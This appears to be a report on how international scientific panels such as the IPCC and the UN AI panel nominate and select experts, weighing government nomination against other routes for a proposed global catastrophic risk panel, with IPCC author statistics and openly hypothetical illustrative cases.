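# How international scientific panels choose their experts: nomination by governments, state delegations and science academies, compared for a panel on catastrophic risks

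## What an international scientific panel is and who decides its membership

An international scientific panel is a group of experts who read the existing research on a problem, judge how solid it is, and report the result to governments. Such a body is usually called an assessment panel, and it is a mandated panel if governments create it by formal decision and receive its reports. The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up in 1988. Other panels deal with radiation, biodiversity and, since 2026, artificial intelligence. Governments may nominate a panel's experts or send them as national delegates, academies of science may put them forward, a chair may pick them, or anyone may apply. Governments have not yet had to decide how to choose experts for a cross-hazard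 panel, a single body that would assess nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI together.

Experts on an international scientific panel mostly read and judge published research. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) describes hundreds of scientists who volunteer as authors, assess the literature, take their drafts through several rounds of review, and state how certain each finding is in words with defined meanings. Unlike a research institute, the IPCC does not run climate models or take measurements (*What literature does the IPCC assess?*, IPCC, 2024). A panel can therefore report gaps in the literature but cannot fill them. For example, *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025), a paper meant to guide the design of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, points out that data are still lacking for some of the regions most vulnerable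 to climate change.

A panel also leaves rule-making to governments and regulators. For example, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the UN General Assembly established in 1955, estimates how much radiation people receive and what harm it does. Governments around the world rely on those estimates when they set safety standards, according to *UNSCEAR*, a short profile by the International Radiation Protection Association. *International Framework Relating to Radiological Protection*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013), describes the steps between the committee's reports and Japanese law. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a private academic body, consults the reports and makes recommendations. The International Atomic Energy Agency issues basic safety standards. The Japanese government takes the recommendations and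 standards into account in its own laws and guidelines.

Assessment is harder to keep separate from negotiation. The IPCC's first mandate, in 1988, included suggesting elements for a possible climate convention, so the early panel was involved in both. According to Hughes, governments separated the two in 1990 by giving the policy responses to a new negotiating committee, whose work led to the UN climate convention of 1992, while the IPCC kept the job of supplying the science. Governments still decide which reports the IPCC writes and go through its summaries line by line. But they are not supposed to bargain over a finding about sea level, for example, the way a delegate at a treaty conference can give way on money to gain something on dates.

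### Nomination, selection, appointment, approval

Three decisions determine who sits on a panel. Nomination puts a person forward as a candidate, selection is the choice among the nominees, and appointment formally gives the selected person a seat. A fourth decision, approval, affects how much of the members' text is kept, because governments decide after the writing whether to accept a report or its summary.

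Lucía Ferreira, an invented crop scientist in Uruguay, estimates how far harvests would fall if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun after a nuclear war. Uruguay's academy of sciences nominates her. Two scientists who lead the panel's group on food read several hundred CVs and choose hers for one of twelve places. She becomes a member when the UN General Assembly votes on the complete list. Two years later, delegates from the member governments meet to go through the summary of her report, and a delegate from a nuclear-armed state asks the chair to cut the sentence containing her estimate.

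Any of these people could have kept her work from reaching governments, but by different means. If Uruguay's agriculture ministry had controlled the nomination and she had once criticised it in print, it might not have put her name forward, and nobody abroad would have known. The two group leaders could have given the place to a climate modeller instead. The General Assembly could have rejected the list, but only in public. The delegates at the end have no say over her membership, only over her sentence. So a panel can have independent members but a summary that governments have cut, or members chosen by ministries but a text that no ministry can change.

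The UN's panel on artificial intelligence divides the decisions much as the invented case does. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), candidates come through a published open call, and names from member states receive "due consideration". The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* puts the field at more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies reviewed. Governments can still contest the appointment in the Assembly. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN information centre UNRIC. Desmarais (2026), reporting for Euronews, gives the result as 117 to 2,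 with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year, but the resolution contains no approval step at which governments vote on the report's text.

The IPCC's procedures for preparing reports (2013) distinguish three levels of government endorsement. "Approval" means that delegates have discussed and agreed a summary line by line. "Adoption" means that they have endorsed a text section by section. "Acceptance" means that they have not discussed the report line by line but consider it a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject. The long scientific reports only need acceptance, so governments most closely scrutinize the short text written for policymakers.

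### Speaking for oneself or for a state

A panel member who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions from a government or an employer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, states this rule on its participant lists. For an advisory group that met in Lyon in March 2024, IARC (2024) noted that members served as individual scientists, did not represent their governments or organisations, and had their affiliations listed only for identification. A state's representative brings a position that colleagues in the capital may have written, and the government can send someone else next time. UNSCEAR's 31 member countries appoint national delegations of scientists.

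Being nominated by a government does not make an expert its representative. If Uruguay's ministry had nominated Ferreira for a seat held in a personal capacity, its role would have ended once it submitted her name. An organisation can include both representatives and experts. The IPCC's members are countries, whose officials make decisions in plenary, while its authors write as experts. Governments also elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work. IPCC procedures allow bureau members to bring a representative of their government to the bureau's sessions, a provision that would make little sense if they already represented it.

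The rule that members serve in a personal capacity concerns instructions and does not change who pays their salaries. Hughes notes that most IPCC authors come from government agencies, laboratories and academic institutions and are not paid for their time as authors, which in practice leaves much of the cost with their employers. Nationality can also matter, even when members do not speak for a country. All 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, yet the UN General Assembly allowed no more than two to share a nationality or an affiliation.

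### What counts as a global catastrophic risk

In December 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk in law as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, 2022). Existential risk is narrower, covering only outcomes that would end in human extinction. Congress gave as examples nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, giant volcanic eruptions, collisions with asteroids or comets, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies.

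Bressler and Alstott (2023) use a narrower definition in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, the main proposal for such a panel that this report considers. They count only risks that could cause a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. This excludes the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population, and the Black Death, which killed about 13%. The wider American definition is probably the better guide for choosing experts, because nobody can tell at the start of a war or an outbreak whether it will stop short of collapse, and largely the same people study both outcomes.

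Even for one hazard, those people come from different disciplines. Ferreira's estimate of lost harvests depends on the mass of smoke in the upper atmosphere, which she cannot calculate herself. Physicists who study fires can calculate it if a specialist in nuclear strategy tells them which targets would burn. Climate modellers then work out how much sunlight would be lost and how much colder it would get. Ferreira's estimate goes to economists, who study which countries would stop exporting grain, and then to specialists in nutrition. Assessing a pandemic requires virologists, epidemiologists, and people who know how laboratories handle dangerous samples and how hospitals run out of supplies. Comparing one hazard with another takes a further skill, because their probabilities can rest on quite different evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate how often a large one should strike,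 but there is no long record of nuclear wars to count.

Governments spread this knowledge across many offices. When Congress ordered a national assessment of global catastrophic risk, it told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate with sixteen groups of officials. The list in the U.S. Code includes the State, Energy, Health, Defense and Treasury departments, the Geological Survey and NASA. This is a problem for any panel that relies on governments to nominate experts. Each IPCC member, for example, deals with that panel through one national office, its focal point. Staff at a focal point in an environment ministry will know the country's climate scientists but may not know who studies engineered viruses. The UN's AI panel avoids part of the problem because its mandate covers only non-military uses, but a panel on nuclear war could not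 exclude military matters.

### The Bressler and Alstott proposal

Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott described in some detail how a panel covering multiple hazards might run. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risks in September 2023, and a version followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as DannyBressler's *The Intergovernmental Panel On Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (2024). The panel would be a subsidiary organ of the UN General Assembly. Each participating country would send one delegate, part diplomat and part scientist, to a Delegates Assembly. The assembly would hold a large meeting every five years and shorter ones annually, and vote remotely in between.

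The delegates elect an Executive Board, with a chair and three vice-chairs, and a separate board of five for each working group. At least two of the five must come from developed economies and two from developing ones, and together they should cover three disciplinary backgrounds. Bressler and Alstott assume two working groups for illustration. One would assess particular hazards, and the other would study questions common to all of them, such as forecasting methods and how one failure spreads into others.

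A report starts when a working group's board proposes a topic. Delegates have one month to vote, late votes do not count, and the topic needs 90% in favour. The board then chooses two team leads, one from a developed and one from a developing economy. For a report on a particular hazard, one lead must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. The team leads choose the authors, with the board's oversight and consent, and the team has about a year to write a first draft. Outside experts review that draft, and experts and delegates review the next. Delegates then vote on the findings as a whole, on the technical summary section by section, and on the summary for policymakers line by line. Each of these needs the endorsement of 90% of delegates. That is easier to reach than the consensus the IPCC requires, but a little over a tenth of the states could still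 block a sentence. The summary for policymakers would also contain explicit recommendations, which the IPCC does not make.

States keep line-by-line approval, but scientific leaders select the authors. The proposal has no nomination stage for authors, whereas in the IPCC governments supply many of the names from which the scientific leadership chooses. Authors need the board's consent but no separate appointment. A team lead who wanted Ferreira for a chapter on food could write to her directly, without waiting for an office in Montevideo to send in her name.

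That saves time, but it makes a lot depend on whom the team leads know. The IPCC's history gives some reason for worry. Hughes reports that its technical support was long based almost entirely at the institution of the co-chair from the developed country, and that those co-chairs' expertise and research networks came to dominate the assessments as a result. Bressler and Alstott require a team lead from a developing economy, which should help. But they would also have the developed economies on each board pay for its staff, much as the IPCC's support units have been funded.

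States would also influence membership indirectly, since their delegates elect the boards that choose the team leads. Bressler and Alstott do not specify who may stand for those boards. If only governments could nominate candidates, government nomination would return, but for the boards, which sit two levels above the authors.

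## Salience, credibility and legitimacy as tests of a panel's design

Whether Bressler and Alstott's way of choosing authors is better than the IPCC's depends on what the choice of experts should achieve. Researchers who study scientific advice often start from three qualities: salience, credibility and legitimacy.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that attempts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the people running them raise salience, credibility and legitimacy together. Credibility is the scientific adequacy of the technical evidence and arguments. Salience is the relevance of the information to decision-makers' needs. Legitimacy concerns how the information was produced. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, call information legitimate when its potential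 users believe that the process that produced it was fair and took account of stakeholders' concerns and insights.

Lucía Ferreira's estimate of lost harvests is credible if her crop models are sound. It is salient if a ministry deciding how much grain to store can use it. It is legitimate if countries that import their grain think the panel gave them a fair hearing. A report needs enough of all three qualities, according to Clark and his co-authors, but even then it may change nothing.

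### The cases behind the three terms

The scheme grew out of studies of environmental and agricultural advice. A working paper by Cash, Clark, Alcock and several others covers water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on eruption warnings, the 2003 paper drew on more than thirty case studies.

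The book *Global Environmental Assessments*, which opens with Clark, Mitchell and Cash's chapter, adds nine case studies. Wendy Torrance asks why the 1985 Villach assessment of climate change transformed the debate when earlier ones had not. Frank Biermann asks why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries. Anthony Patt looks at farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom used El Niño rainfall forecasts to decide what to plant while others ignored them. The remaining chapters cover biosafety rules, acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe, Polish and Bulgarian responses to foreign assessments, long-lasting organic pollutants, sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, and an American aquifer.

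None of the nine chapters is about a weapon or an epidemic, so applying the scheme to a cross-hazard panel takes some extrapolation. One study of global health supports doing so. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* reports that technically good evidence did not by itself win universal agreement on two malaria prevention policies at the World Health Organization. The experts involved also wanted evidence that answered the policy question, and they worried about whether the procedure was legitimate. But malaria infects people every year, and researchers can test treatments in trials. A panel on engineered pandemics would have to rely much more on judgment, because nobody can run a trial of such a pandemic, and outsiders would have more reason to ask whose judgment it was.

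### What a panel gives up when it adds officials

Clark and his co-authors found that a procedure meant to raise one quality often lowered another. People who design an assessment want the best scientists, working apart from politics. They also want people whom governments trust, and those people may know less about the subject.

Suppose the UN creates a panel on engineered pandemics and fills its twelve seats with virologists, epidemiologists and specialists in laboratory safety. Ten of the twelve work in North America or Europe. The panel's main question is how often dangerous microbes escape from high-security laboratories. A middle-income country has just built such a laboratory, and its health ministry suspects that richer countries will use the panel's report as a reason to shut it. To reassure that ministry and others like it, the UN gives four of the seats to health officials.

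The ministries now trust the procedure more, because their own people hear the arguments and see the drafts. The report may also become more salient, because the officials know that their ministers will set laboratory budgets in eighteen months and will want to know what safer ventilation costs, which the scientists had not thought to ask. But four specialists have lost their seats, including the only member who had investigated a laboratory accident. The final report states, in very cautious language, that laboratories might not disclose all their accidents. The evidence may have justified this caution, but virologists outside the panel cannot tell, because they know that an official whose ministry owns one of these laboratories helped write the sentence.

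The panel has lost credibility in two ways, and adding seats would repair only one of them. With sixteen members, the founders could bring back the accident investigator, but the suspicion about the sentence would remain even if the official had done nothing wrong. They could instead keep the twelve specialists, ask ministries for questions at the start, and publish the ministries' written comments on the draft. Outsiders could then see what each ministry had asked for and whether the text changed. The ministries would probably trust this less than a seat, and the extra round of comments would take months.

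Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, looked for such trade-offs in bodies that advise on biodiversity, using "relevance" to mean salience. They held two workshops of eleven people each and interviewed eight scientists and policy-makers, a small sample from one field. A scientist who worked on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, a report for the UN biodiversity convention, said that the summary left out the uncertainty about extinction rates, which the scientists considered one of their main findings. This made the summary's warnings about tipping points easier for delegates to grasp but less credible.

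Another trade-off affects who will accept a seat. Universities reward scientists for publishing papers but seldom for advising governments. One interviewee recalled that volunteers on the UK's National Ecosystem Assessment were worn out thirteen months into the two-year project. A panel that relies on unpaid work may therefore lose the researchers who would add most to its credibility, whoever nominates them.

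### Objections to the three terms

People judge the same panel differently. The officials on the pandemic panel lowered its credibility among virologists and may have raised it in the ministries that sent them. So a claim that a panel gave up credibility for legitimacy is incomplete unless it specifies whose opinion changed. Clark and his co-authors accept this. They treat the three qualities as judgments that different people make about an assessment, and advise its designers to plan for several audiences. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report written after the Covid-19 pandemic, likewise hold that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether evidence gets used. Treating these qualities as perceptions is a fair reply, but it does not settle whose judgment should count for more when, for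 example, nuclear-armed states distrust a panel that everyone else trusts.

Measuring these qualities is harder. Sarkki and his co-authors define credibility as the "(perceived) quality" of knowledge, and the brackets leave it unclear whether they mean that the knowledge is good or that people think so. The two can differ. In 2007 an IPCC report included an unjustified projection that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Until critics noticed, a reader who trusted the IPCC would have found that sentence as credible as the rest. A survey of decision-makers can measure their trust, and according to *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, asking for their views is much easier than proving that evidence changed a decision. But such a survey would have missed the glacier error, and it cannot measure trust in a panel that does not exist yet.

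The scheme can also be made to fit almost any outcome once it is known. Officials who acted on a report will usually say that it was relevant to them, so calling the report salient partly repeats that it succeeded. A report that had all three qualities and still failed does not refute the scheme, because the qualities were never supposed to be sufficient. The researchers' methods do not remove this doubt. For the book's case studies, they first asked why some assessments had influence, then went back to their cases to look for the three qualities that the first round had suggested, though the team also added new cases. Sarkki's workshop participants likewise began with successes and failures they already knew, then linked the reasons for them to the three terms.

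Political circumstances can explain some of the same successes. Torrance gives them a large part in the rise of climate assessments. In the chapter on acid rain, Stacy VanDeveer mostly credits political changes in Central and Eastern Europe, and says the assessments themselves changed less. If they are right, a well-designed panel could do worse than a mediocre one working in more favorable political circumstances.

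Clark and his co-authors answer that they meant to explore propositions which others could test later, so the book cannot serve as the test. A better reply is to use features that anyone can check before a report appears, such as a formal mandate from governments. The *Global Biodiversity Outlook* had no such mandate, and an interviewee told Sarkki's team that officials could ignore it because they had not asked for it or influenced its content. Several participants gave the same reason for the failure of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s. One can predict how governments will treat a planned panel from whether it has a mandate. This prediction could turn out wrong, which makes it more useful than a statement that influential panels are legitimate.

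Some critics would change the list of qualities. According to *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, the three terms mainly reflect scientists' views. More than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector produced a different list: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, keep the three and add iterativity, because scientists and officials usually deal with each other repeatedly and change their opinions along the way. On a standing panel, a minister's trust in the second report will depend on what happened after the first.

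Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, defend the original scheme against newer pressures, including digital technology, demands for equity and what they call a "post-truth world", and tentatively conclude that it remains useful. Cash helped to devise the scheme, so this is weaker evidence than a favourable result from an outsider would be. The three terms work well as a list of ways a panel can fail, but much less well for predicting whether it will succeed.

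### Four working criteria

Comparing ways of choosing experts requires narrower tests than salience, credibility and legitimacy, based on evidence that an outsider can look up. The four tests below cover most of what those older terms do.

| Criterion | Meaning | Observable sign | Older term it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members can reach and publish a finding without instructions or pressure from anyone with a stake in it | Whether a single government or employer can keep someone off the panel or remove a member | Credibility, and the fairness that legitimacy requires |
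| Expertise | Members' knowledge covers the questions the panel must answer | How many questions in the mandate no member has worked on | Mainly credibility, with some effect on salience |
| Speed | The time from a decision to seek advice to a usable answer | Days from the call for names to the last appointment | Salience, sometimes at the expense of the other two |
| Political uptake | Governments use the findings in negotiations, laws, budgets or official positions | A law, budget or negotiating text that cites a finding | None in particular: it is the result that all three should help to produce |

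The indicator of independence is in a panel's rules, so one can check it before the members meet. It doesn't cover financial interests, such as a member's shares in a vaccine company, which conflict-of-interest rules address. Sarkki's team also count the range of a panel's membership as part of its independence, and members who are all free from government control may still come from the same school of thought.

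Counting the questions that no member has worked on tests a panel's expertise more strictly than counting its distinguished members. When the four officials took the seats of four of the pandemic panel's twelve specialists, the panel lost all its first-hand knowledge of laboratory accidents, its main subject. Unpublished work has to count too, because some people who know about weapons or commercial laboratories cannot publish what they know.

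Counting citations in laws and budgets will miss some of a panel's influence. Clark and his co-authors widened their definition of influence for this reason, to include changes in people's beliefs, their goals and how they frame a problem. In Maine and Hawaii, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on how officials managed the coast but contributed to slower changes in how both states dealt with the issue. A citation can also overstate a panel's influence, if a minister had already decided and wanted a respectable source. Still, citations are public and dated, so a researcher can compare them with what the government was planning before the report came out.

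The main weakness of the four criteria is that legitimacy is not a separate criterion. A panel of brilliant, independent scientists, nearly all from rich countries, could do well on the first three and still have little influence on governments elsewhere. This problem would appear only in political uptake, years after anyone could have changed the membership. Whoever applies the criteria should therefore assess uptake country by country, because a global total would hide a result like the one Biermann studied in India.

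Speed fits the older scheme poorly. Later researchers tend to count lateness as a loss of salience, as in *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis*, a comparison of Germany, Switzerland and Italy. But a panel that answers the right question after the vote needs a shorter procedure, while one that answers the wrong question on time needs different questions or different members. Calling both reports "not salient" hides this difference, so the policy-makers in the water sector had a reason to list timing separately.

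Faster work can also reduce credibility and legitimacy, since reviewing a draft and consulting the people it affects both take time. The team behind The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, an international study of what nature is worth in money, faced this problem before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. Policy-makers wanted figures in euros by then, and one participant told Sarkki and his co-authors that it was sometimes hard to support them with science. The early figures won the project an audience, however, and its scientists were able to be more careful later. A panel may be able to publish a first report quickly and take more care with later ones, provided the first contains no serious mistake.

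Most of the remedies for lateness that Sarkki's team suggests depend on knowing the deadline. Scientists can ask when a conference will meet and send interim results before it, but they can't know the date of an outbreak in advance. A standing panel already has its members when an outbreak begins, so it hardly matters then whether choosing them took two months or ten. If governments have to create the panel after the first cases, the time they spend choosing members delays its advice.

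## Government nomination in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The IPCC is only partly a standing panel, because its member governments and the bureau they elect stay in place for a whole assessment cycle but it recruits new authors for every report. In 2025 the bureau chose authors for the Seventh Assessment Report, whose main volumes should start to appear in 2028.

Three working groups write those volumes. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways of limiting it. Two co-chairs lead each group with the help of several vice-chairs, and a technical support unit does the staff work. Within a chapter, lead authors write the sections and coordinating lead authors, usually two, run the team. Review editors make sure the team deals properly with reviewers' comments.

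### From the call for names to the author list

The IPCC's secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, opened nominations on 7 March 2025 by asking member countries, observer organisations and bureau members for names, according to a follow-up letter from the IPCC (2025). Scientists could not apply directly. In its public call, the IPCC (2025) told them to contact a focal point, because only focal points, observer organisations and bureau members could enter names in the online nomination tool. Nominations closed on 17 April.

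Each government runs its own stage in between. In Britain, the focal point works in the climate science team of the energy ministry. According to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*, experts based in the country apply to that office, which nominates those who meet the selection criteria. For the 2025 call, the office set a deadline of 10 April, a week before the IPCC's (UK government, *IPCC 7th Assessment Report (AR7)*, 2025).

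The British ministry may reject hardly any applicants. Hughes's *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how IPCC authors are chosen and work together, reports that 154 people applied for the Fifth Assessment Report and that a small review panel put all of them forward. Of the 63 authors selected, 32 came from just five institutions: the Met Office's Hadley Centre and the universities of Exeter, Oxford, Cambridge and East Anglia. Since the ministry rejected nobody, that concentration must have come from who applied or whom the IPCC chose. Other focal points are more selective, and some governments convene expert committees to help choose nominees.

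According to the IPCC's guide for nominees, each bureau member then marks a first and a second preference among the candidates. The technical support unit drafts a list from these preferences, the bureau comments on it, and the unit prepares a final version for the bureau to approve. The secretariat then sends the invitations.

In 2025 the working groups used longer versions of this procedure. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) describes how staff sorted 1,019 nominations by keywords for expertise. Members of the group's bureau picked 15 people for each chapter, then about nine in a second round. In June the co-chairs proposed complete teams, which the members discussed by email and settled at a meeting in Geneva on 1 July.

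In Working Group II, each bureau member picked 60 people for the whole volume. The co-chairs built the teams from those picks and returned to the full list to fill gaps in fields or regions, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). Working Group III's bureau members first ranked the nominees independently, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). Independent ranking stops a forceful colleague from influencing everyone's first choices. But in Working Groups I and II the co-chairs drafted the teams, so a nominee whom neither co-chair favored would have needed a determined supporter.

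The IPCC's binding procedures set four aims for the make-up of author teams. Teams should reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, and represent different regions, with at least one member, and normally two or more, from developing countries. They should also include both newcomers and people who have worked on IPCC reports before, and balance men and women. These aims do not give a government's candidate priority over an observer organisation's. The bureau may also choose people who are not on any list, if it knows them through their publications.

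On 2 July the three groups presented their lists to the full IPCC bureau, which can object. During the selection for the Fifth Assessment Report, it asked Working Group I to reconsider its geographical balance. Governments' powers at this stage are less clear. The procedures provide for governments' "general guidance and review" and require the working group's bureau to report to the Panel on how it selected the authors. An older version of the IPCC's guide required the Panel to approve the list, but the current version mentions only a report. A government that dislikes an author can therefore complain about the list's balance, but under the current guide it cannot vote on the author. It has more influence earlier, when it nominates candidates and helps elect the bureau.

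### The Seventh Assessment Report in numbers

In August 2025 the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors from 111 countries, about 18% of the 3,771 nominees. Of those chosen, 51% came from developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mostly formerly communist states), and 46% were women. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC had appointed 721 people from just over 90 countries, of whom 44% came from developing and transition countries and 33% were women. Hughes gives 2,858 nominations for that report, so about a quarter succeeded.

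The figure of 3,771 is the sum of the three working groups' totals. Many experts were candidates for more than one group, so an individual's chance of a place was probably somewhat better than 18%.

| Working group | Nominations | Selected | Developing and transition countries: nominated / selected | Women: nominated / selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, physical science | 1,019 | 193 | 485 / 88 | 321 / 83 |
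| II, impacts and adaptation | 1,541 | 249 | 782 / 139 | 676 / 129 |
| III, mitigation | 1,211 | 222 | 590 / 113 | 452 / 92 |
| Total | 3,771 | 664 | 1,857 / 340 | 1,449 / 304 |

Women received 38% of the nominations but 46% of the places, so the bureaus corrected part of the imbalance in the names they received. About 21% of women's nominations succeeded, against 16% of men's. Selection changed the share of developing and transition countries much less, from 49% of the nominations to 51% of the places.

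Success rates varied widely by region around that average. In Working Groups I and II together, 23% of nominations from Africa succeeded, compared with 15% from Europe and 11% from Asia. This is probably because the bureaus wanted every region represented in their teams and had only 286 African nominations to choose from, compared with 670 from Asia. African climate scientists may find it harder to get nominated than to be selected once nominated.

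Experience helped even more. In Working Group I, 43% of nominations of former authors and review editors succeeded, compared with 14% for newcomers. In Working Group II, the figures were 33% and 13%. Former authors may simply be better qualified, and the procedures call for some of them on every team. But Bureau members also already know them, and the figures cannot show how much that matters. Working Group III reported no such gap, though it did not define "new".

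The share of authors from poorer countries also depends on how one assigns a person to a country. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, a Carbon Brief analysis, went by workplace and found authors in 90 countries, with 42% at institutions in the global south. By citizenship, the split between north and south was even. Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, the largest national group, 28 are citizens of other countries. Citizenship might be the measure to use for judging whether Kenyan scientists had a fair chance, but workplace is better for judging whether the panel has members who know how Kenyan institutions cope with drought.

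Money also limits the choice of authors. Governments that can afford it are expected to pay for their own authors' travel, and an IPCC trust fund helps authors from developing countries and countries with economies in transition. Mokssit warned in August 2025 that the fund might be able to support only a limited number of them. Working Group II acknowledged that it had weighed geographical balance against these limits, so a shortage of travel money can affect who is selected in the first place.

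Candidates nominated by observer organisations seem to do about as well as the rest. Future Earth, an international network of researchers on sustainability, nominated 27 people, and five (19%) gained places. The five named in its announcement are four lead authors and one review editor, all positions that the IPCC's own total includes. Two more successes would have raised the rate to 26%, and two fewer would have cut it to 11%. The sample gives no sign that the bureau disfavours observers' candidates, but it is far too small to rule that out.

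### Who put the names forward

The announcement of the 664 does not show who nominated whom. The IPCC did publish this for the scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, where experts drafted the outlines of the three volumes. Names for a scoping meeting come from the same three sources: governments, observer organisations and bureau members. The list has 241 people on it, including 34 who attended as members of the bureau. Counting the nominations of the other 207, with the European Union as an observer, gives this result:

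| Nominated by | People |
|---|---|
| One or more governments, but no observer organisation | 144 |
| Observer organisations, but no government | 30 |
| Both a government and an observer organisation | 22 |
| Bureau members only | 11 |

Governments had therefore backed 166 of the 207, or 80%. Twelve of those 166 also had a nomination from the bureau. The other 41 people reached the meeting without any government's support.

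Among them were Friederike Otto and Joeri Rogelj, climate scientists at Imperial College London, which is an observer organisation and nominated them both. The British government had not necessarily refused them, since they may never have applied to it. Ten of the 11 people nominated only by bureau members were citizens of developing countries. The procedures ask bureau members to help find experts in their own regions, and they seem to have done so here.

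Governments can also nominate scientists from other countries. Guatemala was the only nominator of Ruth Cerezo Mota, a Mexican citizen at Mexico's national university, and of Estefania Quenta Herrera, a Bolivian at a university in Bolivia. If Uruguay's ministry had left Lucía Ferreira off its list because she once criticised it, she could still have been nominated by an observer organisation, a bureau member or another government. She would, however, have needed to know about these routes and find someone willing to nominate her.

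The list has two weaknesses as evidence. It covers only people the bureaus selected, so it cannot show whether governments' candidates were more likely to be selected than others. Also, an observer organisation that nominates experts may itself be close to a government. The King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center, a Saudi institute with observer status, nominated two of its own researchers, both of whom Saudi Arabia also nominated.

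### Scientists whom nobody nominates

There is no list of the qualified people whose names were never submitted to the IPCC. Researchers know about them mostly from surveys and from interviews such as those Hughes held with authors, officials and bureau members, largely in 2010 and 2011.

In 2009 the IPCC surveyed its members about the participation of developing countries, and only 38 of 194 replied. Among those that did, half of the developing and transition countries had nominated nobody for the Fourth Assessment Report, while more than 90% of the developed countries had made nominations. Hughes points out that the true figure was probably worse, because governments interested in the IPCC are more likely to answer a survey about it.

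Some governments lacked the staff to pass on a call for nominations and collect the responses. Scientists from developing countries also told the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, that focal points either did not know the relevant researchers or gave politics more weight than qualifications. Webinars may help focal points that do not know the researchers, and IPCC bureau members helped to run almost twenty of them during the 2025 call. But a webinar will not change the list of a focal point that prefers loyal scientists, so those it leaves out need another nominator.

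In the early assessments, scientists usually nominated themselves, and authorship depended largely on scientific reputation and on whom the organisers knew. Working Group I's part of the first report, in 1990, had 35 authors from 12 countries, including one lead author each from Brazil, China and India. Research on climate change then grew rapidly, governments took more interest in the reports, and public attacks on the second report led the IPCC to adopt tighter written procedures in 1999. Scientists can still volunteer, but they now do so through a focal point or an observer organisation, which decides whether to pass on their names.

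The informal system was not very open. Members of the early chapter teams often asked colleagues at their own institutions to contribute, and some of those colleagues became full members of the teams.

The IPCC still recruits contributing authors in this way. They supply a passage of text, a graph or some data, and chapter teams find them through their own networks, without formal nomination. In the first four assessments, 90% of them came from countries listed in Annex I of the climate convention, essentially the industrialised world. Recruitment through scientists' own contacts has therefore drawn on a narrower range of countries than formal nomination does today. The comparison is not exact, because a lead author who needs a contribution quickly has good reason to ask someone nearby.

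The measures of merit favour the same countries. Support units have compared candidates by citation counts and by the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Hughes cites a 2003 survey of journals in which English-speaking countries published 66% of the indexed science journals and 85% of those in social science. A Reuters ranking of a thousand leading climate scientists listed five in Africa, four of them in South Africa. A bureau that relied only on such measures would rarely choose a hydrologist from Niger, even one who knew the Sahel well. Hughes notes that bureau members sometimes adjust the measures for regional circumstances.

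### Whose judgment counts in a chapter team

A place on the author list does not guarantee influence over the text. Most chapters have one coordinating lead author from a developed country and one from a developing or transition country. All of Hughes's interviews suggested that the developed-country author led the work.

Participants disagree about the reason. In the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire, one coordinating lead author complained that half the lead authors of a chapter in the Fourth Assessment Report were not competent, and blamed appointments made for political balance. A lead author from a developing country wrote that colleagues had been welcoming but that the group from poorer countries was "out of our intellectual depth". If they are right, the geographic rules deprive the panel of some expertise. But these are individual opinions about work done some twenty years ago,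 and the people judging their colleagues' competence had their own standing to protect.

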